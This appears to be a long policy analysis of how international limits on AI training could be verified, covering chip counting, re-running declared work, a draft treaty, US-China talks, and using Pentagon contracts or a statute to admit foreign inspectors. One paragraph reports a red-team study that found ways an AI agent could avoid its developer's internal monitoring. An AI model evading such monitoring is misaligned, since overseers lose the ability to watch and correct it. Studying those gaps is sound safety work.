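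In May 2026, the DFARS's *Contract clause* (2026) still required the clause in the same kinds of contracts as in 2009. But new contracts may not include it, because since February 17, 2026, contracting officers have had to use a rewritten version of the part of the rulebook that contained this requirement. The change was made by *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 4*, from the Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War. It follows an executive order to remove rules that are neither required by statute nor essential to sound procurement.

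The old instruction belonged to a group of rules on protecting classified information in industry. That subject moved to another part of the rulebook. The December 2025 version of the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* prescribes two clauses on it, neither about the IAEA. *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*, by the law firm Miles & Stockbridge, describes these changes as technically temporary exceptions to the official text. It is therefore uncertain whether new contracts still include the clause, though it should still apply to older contracts that contain it unless the parties amend them.

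If the clause is gone, companies must still file their reports and the IAEA keeps the same rights. But the Pentagon would no longer get direct warnings from its contractors, and would depend more on the Commerce Department and the NRC to notice when a reportable laboratory is next to a defense project.

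## Proposals to inspect AI developers, 2023 to 2026

No treaty gives foreign inspectors a right to enter an AI company or its data centers, but since 2023 researchers have worked out in some detail what such inspectors could check. Several of them started from the treaties that brought inspectors to missile and chemical plants. Mauricio Baker's early study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), reviewed nuclear agreements, including the INF Treaty, for lessons about AI. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) cited the OPCW's inspections as a sign that governments already know how to oversee industries with both civilian and military uses.

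*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with arms control inspections. It begins with the American inspectors at Votkinsk and the Soviet inspectors at the Hercules plant, then proposes a new AI inspectorate modeled on the OPCW, especially on how the OPCW involves industry.

Most of this work addresses the technical problem of how one country can prove to another what its AI chips have been used for without giving away its best models.

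### Counting chips and guarding the doors

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) begins with a proposal that each country declare which data centers hold AI chips and how many. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample of the chips against their identification numbers, and install cameras. Seals on the servers would show whether anyone had opened them to swap a chip or disable a monitoring device.

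The two governments would also jointly watch the fences and doors so that nobody could carry chips out. Scher and Thiergart cite START's annex on continuous monitoring as the precedent for this. The same rules would have applied at Thiokol's plant in Promontory if Russian inspectors had ever gone there.

These checks would reveal how much computing capacity a company has, which its competitors would like to know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers this information much less sensitive than records of what the chips did, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

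Physical inspection is also the most practical method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. A bigger weakness is that inspectors can count only the chips they know about. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably find a secret data center, because AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. They prefer to track each new chip from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to trace.

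### Checking what the chips did

A chip count does not show whether a company is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. The table lists the main ways to tell the two apart, along with the physical checks. The last column gives Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of how long each would take to develop.

| Check | What it would show | What it could expose | Time needed |
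|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing a site could do | The company's capacity | Under 1 year |
| Watching the doors | Whether chips enter or leave | Deliveries and repairs | Under 2 years |
| Slowing the links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train one large model together | The layout of the network | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use with a known pattern | Whether the chips are still doing approved work | Code, while inspectors record the pattern | Under 2 years |
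| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the declared work took place | Model weights, data and code, if security fails | 1 to 5 years |

Slowing the links works because large-scale training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a smaller group can answer text questions on its own. A data center could have fast connections within groups of 128 chips and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see any code. But the limits might also prevent the company from generating images or video, and engineers are getting better at training models over slow connections.

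Power use is easier to fake. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a company could disguise training by running it about 20 percent slower. They suggest that inspectors first read the code while the chips do an approved job, and record how much power the chips draw. After that, the inspectors would need only the power readings, unless the pattern changed. To protect the code, the inspectors could live at the site and have little contact with their home country, a stricter rule than the Soviet inspectors at Magna had.

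Re-running part of the training gives the strongest evidence. During training, a company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. A separate computer can start from one checkpoint, repeat the declared training with the same data and code, and check whether the result approximately matches the next checkpoint. The computer has to repeat only a small part of the work, but it needs access to the company's most valuable secrets.

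### A draft treaty with strict limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models.

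The limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would bar their developers from training models on that scale again. The treaty would also require anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could affect universities and small firms as well as the largest developers.

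At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips. The draft's supporters hope that security features in later chips would reduce the need for visits. They acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

The draft would also restrict some AI research, which is harder to inspect because a researcher may need only a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, reviews of training code and search warrants.

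### How an inspector could check a training limit

Suppose the limit of 10^24 operations is in force, and a company opens a data center on June 1 with 1,000 chips. Each can do at most 10^15 operations a second in practice, so together they can do about 2.6 × 10^24 in 30 days. The company declares that it used 0.6 × 10^24 to train a new model and 1.7 × 10^24 to answer customers' questions with an approved one. The remaining 0.3 × 10^24 is idle time and repairs, but the inspector cannot confirm this.

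1. The inspector counts the chips and checks the seals and camera footage. Nobody has added any chips, so the total of 2.6 × 10^24 is right.
2. Throughout June, devices on the network cables have been computing a hash of the data that goes in and out. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The inspector receives only the hashes and the times. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a system of this kind.
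3. On July 1, the inspector picks 100 blocks of customer work and 30 stretches of the training run at random. The company has to produce the original data for each. It cannot rewrite its records at this point, because the new version would not match the hashes.
4. A secure computer repeats the sampled work and tells the inspector only whether the results match. It also checks that the new model started from random numbers, so the company cannot have brought in a half-trained model from another site.
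5. If everything matches, the worst case is that the company secretly spent all the unexplained 0.3 × 10^24 on the new model. The total would then be 0.9 × 10^24, which is still under the limit.

To exceed the limit, the company would have to pass off at least another 0.1 × 10^24 operations of training as customer work, or about 6 percent of the customer work it declared. If 6 percent of the blocks were fake, the chance of all 100 sampled blocks being genuine would be 0.94^100, or about 0.2 percent.

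Both sides have to trust the secure computer because the model weights go into it. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, the inspecting side would supply the computer and guard its hardware, while the company would control the room around it and limit how much information could leave. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes a similar design that would keep all confidential data on the company's site.

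The calculation gives less assurance over a longer period because unexplained operations add up. If another 0.3 × 10^24 went unexplained in July, the hidden training could bring the model's total to 1.2 × 10^24. The inspector would have to keep a running total of unexplained operations or get the company to account for more of them.

The example also assumes that the inspector knows what share of the chips' maximum capacity was used. According to Baker and colleagues, this ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a 10^25-operation run that takes 1.5 × 10^25 operations with the repeats included. If the company in the example falsely claimed to have repeated half its training calculations, it could hide another 0.3 × 10^24 operations.

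An honest company could fail the check. Cankaya warns that a hash might not match because of a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of data. If inspectors ignored such mismatches, cheats could pass off violations as errors, but treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. The governments would need an agreed way to investigate, much as American and Soviet experts had to settle the dispute over CargoScan at Votkinsk.

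### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods, because any single one might fail. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

Security features inside the chips could give inspectors the most information, but researchers have repeatedly broken into similar features. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Companies could fit existing chips with the recording devices and sensors, although precise measurements might require millions of them.

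The methods that rely on people are closer to ready. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. A company that broke an agreement with a project of that size would have to trust many employees to keep quiet. But a government could restrict the secret to a small, closely watched group, and fewer people will need to know as AI does more of the engineering.

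All six methods are for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They could miss smaller projects, including dangerous uses of already-trained models.

### Where the comparison with a truck fails

At Magna, a Soviet inspector could let a truck go without knowing what was in it if it was too small to hold a Pershing stage. Slow links between groups of chips work similarly, because an inspector does not have to know what the chips are calculating if the links are too slow for large-scale training. Chips are also physical objects, so guards can stop a truck carrying them.

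Model weights are harder to track than missiles because they can be copied and sent over a network. When a rocket stage leaves a plant, the plant has one fewer, and an inspector who misses it has missed at most one missile. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place and can make more copies later. For example, 2 terabytes of weights could leave a data center in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the data center limited its outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, which would give guards a much better chance of noticing it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides monitor network traffic for this reason. But if even one copy got out, the inspector would have to search for it anywhere in the world.

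Hercules made its motors at its own site, but an AI developer may be far from the chips that train its models. It can rent them from a cloud provider in another country or divide the work among several data centers. An inspector at the developer's headquarters might find only desks and laptops, while the data center's owner might not know what the developer was doing there. If inspectors found a violation, they would have to decide whether to blame the developer, the data center's owner or the government.

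A training limit also becomes outdated. The length of a Pershing stage did not change between 1988 and 2001, but better methods let developers build a more capable model each year with the same amount of computing. A limit of 10^24 operations would therefore have to fall over time to prevent equally capable models, and inspectors would have to visit smaller and smaller sites.

The equipment doesn't reveal its purpose either. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. In this respect they are more like a drug company's fermenter than a rocket motor. The hashes give AI inspectors one advantage, though, because an AI company cannot erase a record that the inspectors already hold, the way a drug company can sterilize a fermenter before a visit.

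### What the designs assume about companies

Most of these proposals treat the host government and its companies as one party. Baker and colleagues assume that a government can constrain the private companies on its territory. Cankaya assumes, as a worst case, that the government and all its companies are cheating together. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves legal and commercial obstacles out of its analysis.

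This is reasonable for engineers who want a system that can withstand a determined state, but it does not address resistance from companies, which governments have already faced. Pfizer delayed a visit that the US government had promised to Russia, and an AI developer would have more to protect than Pfizer did.

Belfield's proposal would give companies a reason to cooperate, because only developers that accept oversight would be allowed to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This permission would work much like a reactor license.

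Staffing could also give companies reason to worry. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The people best able to inspect one developer would also be attractive hires for its competitors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying mainly on remote monitoring, with visits to the largest sites and to any that look suspicious. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. That could avoid the problem that has left the OPCW's challenge inspections unused. But a faulty sensor could then send foreign inspectors to an innocent company.

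### Who can look inside AI companies now

Outsiders already examine frontier models, but mostly by testing them rather than by inspecting the places where companies train them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that it had tested two OpenAI models with their safeguards off. According to Baker and colleagues, it has also run a pilot with Anthropic that used hardware security features to keep a safety test confidential. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not how much computing went into it or whether the company has a stronger model that it has not handed over.

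*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), from the evaluation group METR, describes how two outside researchers spent three weeks testing the way OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training.

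None of this gives a rival government access. The United States can screen American evaluators and prosecute those who steal secrets, and British testers come from a close ally. A Chinese inspector would report to a rival government, as the Soviet inspectors in San Diego did. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American developers stopped work, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The theft of model weights could eliminate a lead of that size almost immediately.

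Belfield proposes that governments first audit data centers in their own countries, and that an international agency try out inspections later. This order seems sensible because companies would learn how to host inspectors before foreign ones arrived, as General Dynamics did when American officers rehearsed the Soviet visit to Plant 19.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows that many employees want some form of international restraint, but the signatories cannot open their companies' data centers to inspectors.

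The United States and China had already agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China could presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

Talks between the United States and China have so far focused on warnings. Before they began, the United States wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that on September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but did not include controls on chip exports.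 The countries held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

During Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The terms in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention inspections or any other way to verify a limit on AI. The next round of talks was due in November but had not taken place by November 17. That day, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a channel depends on each government to report its own companies' accidents and gives the other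 government no way to check those reports.

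## Could government contracts open AI developers to foreign inspectors?

The Pentagon already buys AI from several companies that a foreign inspector would want to visit. In July 2025, its digital and AI office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, the US government could try to use such agreements to require companies to admit inspectors. It would not have to wait for Congress to pass a law, and a company that signed would have consented to inspections in advance.

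### How much the money matters

Exact figures for how much Hercules and General Dynamics depended on defense sales in 1988 are not readily available, but Hercules's workforce gives a rough idea. An undated company profile, *Hercules Inc*, lists 25,448 employees, so the roughly 4,000 in the Utah rocket business made up about 16 percent.

Some of the motors may have gone into civilian rockets, so 16 percent may overstate Hercules's defense work. But the figure leaves out the company's other military business, such as the Radford Army Ammunition Plant, which it was running in 1990 (Roanoke Times, *Hercules Quarterly Earnings Off 25*). General Dynamics was mainly a defense company, so it presumably depended on the Pentagon much more.

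The timing also helped the government. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1989-1990* reported record sales for 1988, but also signs that military business would decline after four years of shrinking defense budgets. A contractor that annoyed the Pentagon that year could not count on finding other military orders.

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, by contrast, is worth very little relative to the company's revenue. The agreement pays at most $200 million over two years. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which Anthropic takes in $200 million about every 26 hours. In the third quarter of 2025, just after it signed the agreement, its revenue was $1.4 billion. The maximum payment of $100 million a year has therefore fallen from about 1.8 percent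 of its annual revenue to 0.15 percent.

That maximum may overstate what the agreement pays. The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 when it signed, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, a page in a database of government contracts. But Anthropic has other defense customers. In 2026 court filings, its executives said more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Defense Department contracts was at risk, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* gives a broader estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from work for the department.

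The table compares these amounts with the company's revenue. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the year will be about $50.2 billion.

| Measure of dependence | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hercules, Utah rocket workers, late 1980s | 4,000 ÷ 25,448 | 16% |
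| Anthropic, 2025 Pentagon agreement at its maximum | $0.1 billion ÷ $68 billion | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, existing and expected Pentagon contracts | $0.15 billion ÷ $50.2 billion | 0.3% |
| Anthropic, all Pentagon work, if worth $500 million | $0.5 billion ÷ $50.2 billion | 1% |
| Anthropic, loss of all federal and defense-contractor business, if worth $3 billion | $3 billion ÷ $50.2 billion | 6% |

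The amounts in the last two rows are guesses, because the filings give only "hundreds of millions" and "multiple billions". Even the highest share is well below the rough figure for Hercules. For the other developers, a contract worth $100 million a year would be less than 1 percent of revenue at any company that earns more than $10 billion a year, as Google has for a long time.

In early 2026, Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon over how its models could be used. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree or be designated a supply chain risk and cut off from the department's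 partners. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the threat. The company sued, and its revenue kept growing.

This was an imperfect test, because the court suspended the government's measures on March 26, before they could do their full damage. The government also wanted something from Anthropic, and officials kept negotiating after they announced the penalties, telling the company that "we are very close here".

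Other developers may be easier to persuade than Anthropic. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an amended OpenAI contract is dated February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. But letting the military use a model more freely is a much smaller concession than letting a rival government's inspectors into a company's data centers.

### Which sites a contract can cover

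A contract covers the work the government is paying for, which may have little to do with the training that a treaty would limit. Suppose the Navy buys a model that a company trained in Ohio in March. In June, the company starts training a much larger model in Texas for its commercial customers. The Navy has an interest in how the company trained the first model, since flaws from training could affect the product, but it has bought nothing that depends on the second. Foreign inspectors would be more interested in the second model, because training it might exceed the treaty's limit.

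The company could still agree to open both sites if it wanted the contract enough. But it might later change its mind and argue that the government had no right to demand the Texas inspection in return for a Navy contract. Courts have upheld conditions rationally connected to the bargain, so the company's promise about the Ohio site would be much easier to defend than its promise about the Texas site.

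The company may also not control the building. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion in spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan. The Register, in an article that Tsai quotes, reports that much of Anthropic's computing power comes from companies that are both its customers and its competitors. If one of them owned the Texas data center, the developer could invite inspectors and the owner could still refuse them entry. The owner would have good reason to refuse if the building also held other customers' data.

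A flow-down would not necessarily solve this, because a lease on chips for commercial training is not normally a subcontract for the Navy's work. The HigherGov page for Anthropic's 2025 agreement lists no subcontracts and gives the Washington area as the main place of work. An inspector who visited the place of work under that agreement might never see a data center.

Developers could probably do more than the Pentagon to get the cloud providers they rent from to cooperate. Anthropic's spending commitments are more than 4,000 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement, so a cloud provider would be reluctant to lose it as a customer. Anthropic also plans to replace some of its short-term rentals with dedicated infrastructure, where access for inspectors should be easier to arrange.

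### Commercial terms and "other transactions"

Many AI purchases do not use the kind of contract that contains the 2009 nuclear clause. Anthropic's 2025 agreement is an "other transaction", which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible but legally binding way to pay for research and prototypes without all the rules for traditional contracts. An AI access clause in the Pentagon's contracting rulebook would not automatically apply to such an agreement, so officials would have to negotiate it with each company.

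Using government contracts to open AI developers to foreign inspectors may be easier than it sounds. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A similar order could require a clause giving inspectors access, although Anthropic's response shows that such an order does not force a company to sign.

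Other transactions also omit some useful rules. Anthropic's agreement is exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, the government's rules for how contractors calculate their costs. If inspectors stopped a training run for a day, the company and the Pentagon might disagree about what the lost day was worth, so the clause would need its own formula for calculating that amount.

Ordinary commercial purchases are harder to adapt. Since a 1994 law, federal agencies have bought commercial products largely on the terms other customers get. They can add clauses that a law or executive order requires, but any other clause is supposed to fit customary commercial practice unless an official approves an exception. Chatbot subscriptions do not customarily include data center access for foreign inspectors, so a clause requiring it would need a law, an executive order or an approved exception.

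The developer may not be the government's contractor. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Anthropic's national security models through other companies' platforms. An access clause in the platform company's government contract would bind the developer only if the two companies also included it in their own agreement.

Developers are also likely to resist because they already disagree with the Pentagon about much smaller concessions. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes tensions in late 2025 over intellectual property and how the department could use AI systems. According to Biddle, the 2025 agreements require companies to share some information, including briefings on how their models perform, but letting inspectors from a rival country into a data center would be a much larger concession.

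Secrecy is another problem, because a foreign government could not rely on an access clause it had never seen. Biddle and colleagues at The Intercept had to sue to get the contract documents, and many of those were heavily redacted. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems are often hidden from Congress. The United States would have to publish the access clause or give the foreign government a copy.

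### Reimbursement and indemnity

Reimbursement repays a company for the costs of an inspection, such as the beds and meals that General Dynamics supplied in San Diego. Indemnity is a promise to cover possible future losses, such as those from a lawsuit over leaked data. Hercules learned the difference in a case about a chemical it made for the military two decades before Soviet inspectors came to Magna.

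During the Vietnam War, Hercules and a smaller firm, Wm. T. Thompson, made Agent Orange, which American forces used to strip leaves off trees. The government dictated the formula. Hercules wanted the business, but Thompson took its contract only after the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, according to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996). That 1950 law lets the government make companies fill orders for national defense. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on the chemical. The companies settled, then asked the government to repay them.

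They had two main arguments.

1. A government that supplies detailed specifications implicitly promises that they are sound. The companies said this promise should cover the cost of the veterans' claims.
2. The government had demanded the chemical, controlled how they made it and knew more about its dangers. The companies said it had therefore implicitly agreed to protect them from lawsuits.

The companies' lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that this was "a case about simple fairness" (oral argument transcript, *Hercules, Incorporated v. United States*), but the companies lost on both points (*Hercules, Inc. v. United States*, 1996). The Court held that the promise about specifications did not cover other people's claims after the work was finished. It also found no implied agreement to indemnify, even for Thompson, which had acted under threat of civil and criminal penalties. One reason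 was the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars federal employees from promising money that Congress has not provided. Another was that Congress had already created ways to promise indemnity expressly (LexPlug, *Hercules, Inc. v. United States*).

An AI developer should therefore be wary of an official who says the government will take care of any problems. Suppose a visitor copies a hospital's medical records during an inspection, and the hospital sues the developer for $50 million. A clause that reimburses the developer for hosting inspectors would cover staff time and temporary screens, but probably not the lawsuit. Without an express indemnity, the developer would have to make much the same argument that Hercules lost.

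Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the President authorize agencies to make contracts outside the usual rules when this would help national defense. Under an executive order, the Defense Department and several other agencies can use the law to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks", which the contract must define. An inspection under an AI treaty might qualify as helping national defense, but it is unclear whether officials would treat the theft of model weights as unusually hazardous.

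The standard indemnity clause would also be a poor fit, because it traditionally covers third parties' claims and damage to the contractor's property but excludes the contractor's lost profits. A developer whose weights are stolen still has the original copy, so most of its loss would be future profit. If a theft cost Anthropic 10 percent of its revenue for a year, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, it would lose $6.8 billion in sales, or 34 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

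Private insurance may not fill the gap. Anthropic has warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. The theft of a model might cost less than such an incident, but the claim would still be unusually large.

### What an access clause could contain

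Unlike the 2009 nuclear clause, an AI clause would need to require companies to admit foreign inspectors. In plain words, it might provide the following.

1. The company will admit inspectors and their American escorts within 24 hours of notice to any site where it trains a model above an agreed size, whether or not the government is buying that model.
2. The company consents to these visits in advance and will not require a warrant. It keeps its right to one for any search outside the clause.
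3. Inspectors may count chips, examine seals and receive the results of checks on declared work. They may not see or copy model weights, code or customers' data. The company may cover equipment, but must offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.
4. If the company and the escorts disagree about a request, the item stays sealed and under camera until the two governments settle the matter.
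5. The US government pays for staff time, equipment and idle chips at rates fixed in advance.
6. The US government covers other people's claims arising from an inspection. If an inspector leaks a secret, it also covers the company's own losses, including lost profits, up to a stated amount.
7. The company puts the same duties into its agreements with cloud providers and the owners of its chips and buildings. It will not train a model above the agreed size at a site whose owner refuses.
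8. These duties last as long as the treaty does, even if the government stops buying from the company, and pass to anyone who buys the business.

Paragraph 2 relies on the cases where contractors had agreed to government audits. Congress prohibited this kind of bargain for chemical inspections, so it might do the same for AI.

The payments in paragraph 5 could be large. Assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour, a visit that stopped 100,000 chips for 24 hours would cost $4.8 million in idle time. A Soviet visit to General Dynamics probably cost well under $1 million. Inspectors could avoid most of the expense by working from records while the chips kept running.

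Paragraph 7 would be the hardest to negotiate. A cloud provider might accept inspectors in one tenant's hall but not in the corridors it shares with others. It would then have to build a separate entrance, and someone would have to pay for it. Under the paragraph, providers that refuse inspectors would lose the developer's largest training runs, which gives them a reason to cooperate. A developer that owned all its data centers would have an easier time, which could put smaller firms that rent at a disadvantage.

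Paragraph 8 is necessary because treaties usually last longer than contracts. Anthropic's agreement is due to end by July 2027, two years after it began, whereas Soviet and Russian inspectors were at Magna for 13 years. Hercules sold its aerospace business in 1995, according to its annual report (Hercules, 1996), but the inspectors stayed because the United States still owed Moscow access to the plant, whoever owned it.

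### If a company declines

A company can avoid all of these duties by not signing a contract. Anthropic, for example, would be giving access to a business that brings in tens of billions of dollars a year in return for a contract worth less than 1 percent of that revenue. A developer that had secretly broken the training limit, the kind a foreign government would most want to inspect, would have even more reason to refuse.

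The Pentagon can switch to other AI suppliers, but that would not help the inspectors, because a company that has already lost a contract has less reason to fear losing it. By June 2026, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

The government could apply more pressure through developers' other customers. Many defense contractors use commercial AI, and Anthropic estimated that it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from contractors and other customers tied to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon required its contractors to use only models from developers that admitted inspectors, a developer that refused would lose the contractors' business as well as its own Pentagon contracts.

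It is uncertain how far such a rule could go. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the supply chain designation covered only customers' use of Claude, Anthropic's model, as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. In August 2026, the district court held that Hegseth had exceeded his authority by banning contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But in September an appeals court upheld the designation in a related case (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. A purchasing rule limited to defense work would probably be safer than a general boycott, but it would put less pressure on the developer.

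Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, as the government had against Thompson. The government would then be compelling the company by statute rather than bargaining with it. The Act is used to make companies supply goods and services, and admitting a foreign government's inspectors probably does not count as either. If it did, the Agent Orange case suggests that the company would have no implied right to indemnity.

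Developers might sign if their competitors did too. A company that opened its data centers alone would take on costs and risks that its rivals avoided. The government could write the inspection clause so that it took effect only after every leading American developer had signed, which would remove the fear of going first. But any one of them could then block the arrangement by refusing to sign, and a new company could grow large enough to matter without having signed anything.

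Developers need land and power for large data centers more than they need the government's money. The government could also lease them federal land with a power supply and make inspections a condition of the lease. This condition would be easier to defend in court than one in a Navy software contract because it would concern the building that the inspectors wanted to see. The government would also own the site, as it apparently did at Air Force Plant 19. But the lease would not give inspectors access to data centers that companies had already built or rented elsewhere.

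## Could a statute open AI developers to foreign inspectors?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, Congress could require every company with enough chips to admit inspectors. Unlike a condition in a government contract, which a developer can avoid by declining the contract, the law would also bind companies that sell nothing to the government. The closest model is the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which already opens private plants to international inspectors. The table compares its main terms with what an AI version would need.

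| Subject | 1998 chemical law | AI version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Plants report listed chemicals above set amounts | Data centers report chips, and developers report training runs | With changes |
| Routine visits | At most plants, no more than two a year | Frequent visits or permanent monitoring | With major changes |
| Visits on suspicion | Consent or a criminal warrant | The same, if breaking the limit is a crime | Yes, but it may be slow |
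| Excluded data | Research, pricing, personnel and other records | Model weights, code and customers' data, except in sealed checks | With changes |
| Samples | Must stay in the United States | Data for repeated calculations stays on site | Yes |
| People leaving the site | Exempt from inspection | Some check for storage drives | No |
| Leaked secrets | The government pays, then tries to recover the money | The same, for much larger sums | Only in part |
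| Fines for refusal | Up to $25,000 a day | Court orders, or fines tied to revenue | No |
| Refusal by the President | Any site, on security grounds | Only particular checks, with a substitute | Not as written |

### Who declares and what triggers a visit

An AI law would need two kinds of declaration, because developers often rent their chips. The owner of a data center would report how many chips it has and who uses them. The developer would report each large training run and where it took place. If a data center reported that one customer had used 20,000 chips throughout May, and no developer had declared a run there, inspectors would know to start with that discrepancy.

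The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets limits of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility and 10^22 operations without approval. These are a possible starting point, but they leave a gap. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 16 of them would pass 10^22 in about 18 days, so someone with too few chips to attract attention could finish a run that needed approval. The gap is tolerable because the same chips would take almost five years to reach 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft bans runs outright.

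The chemical law exempts weak mixtures, such as those with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical. Exempting small training runs would be riskier, because a developer can start each run from the result of the last one. An AI law would have to count all the training that went into a model.

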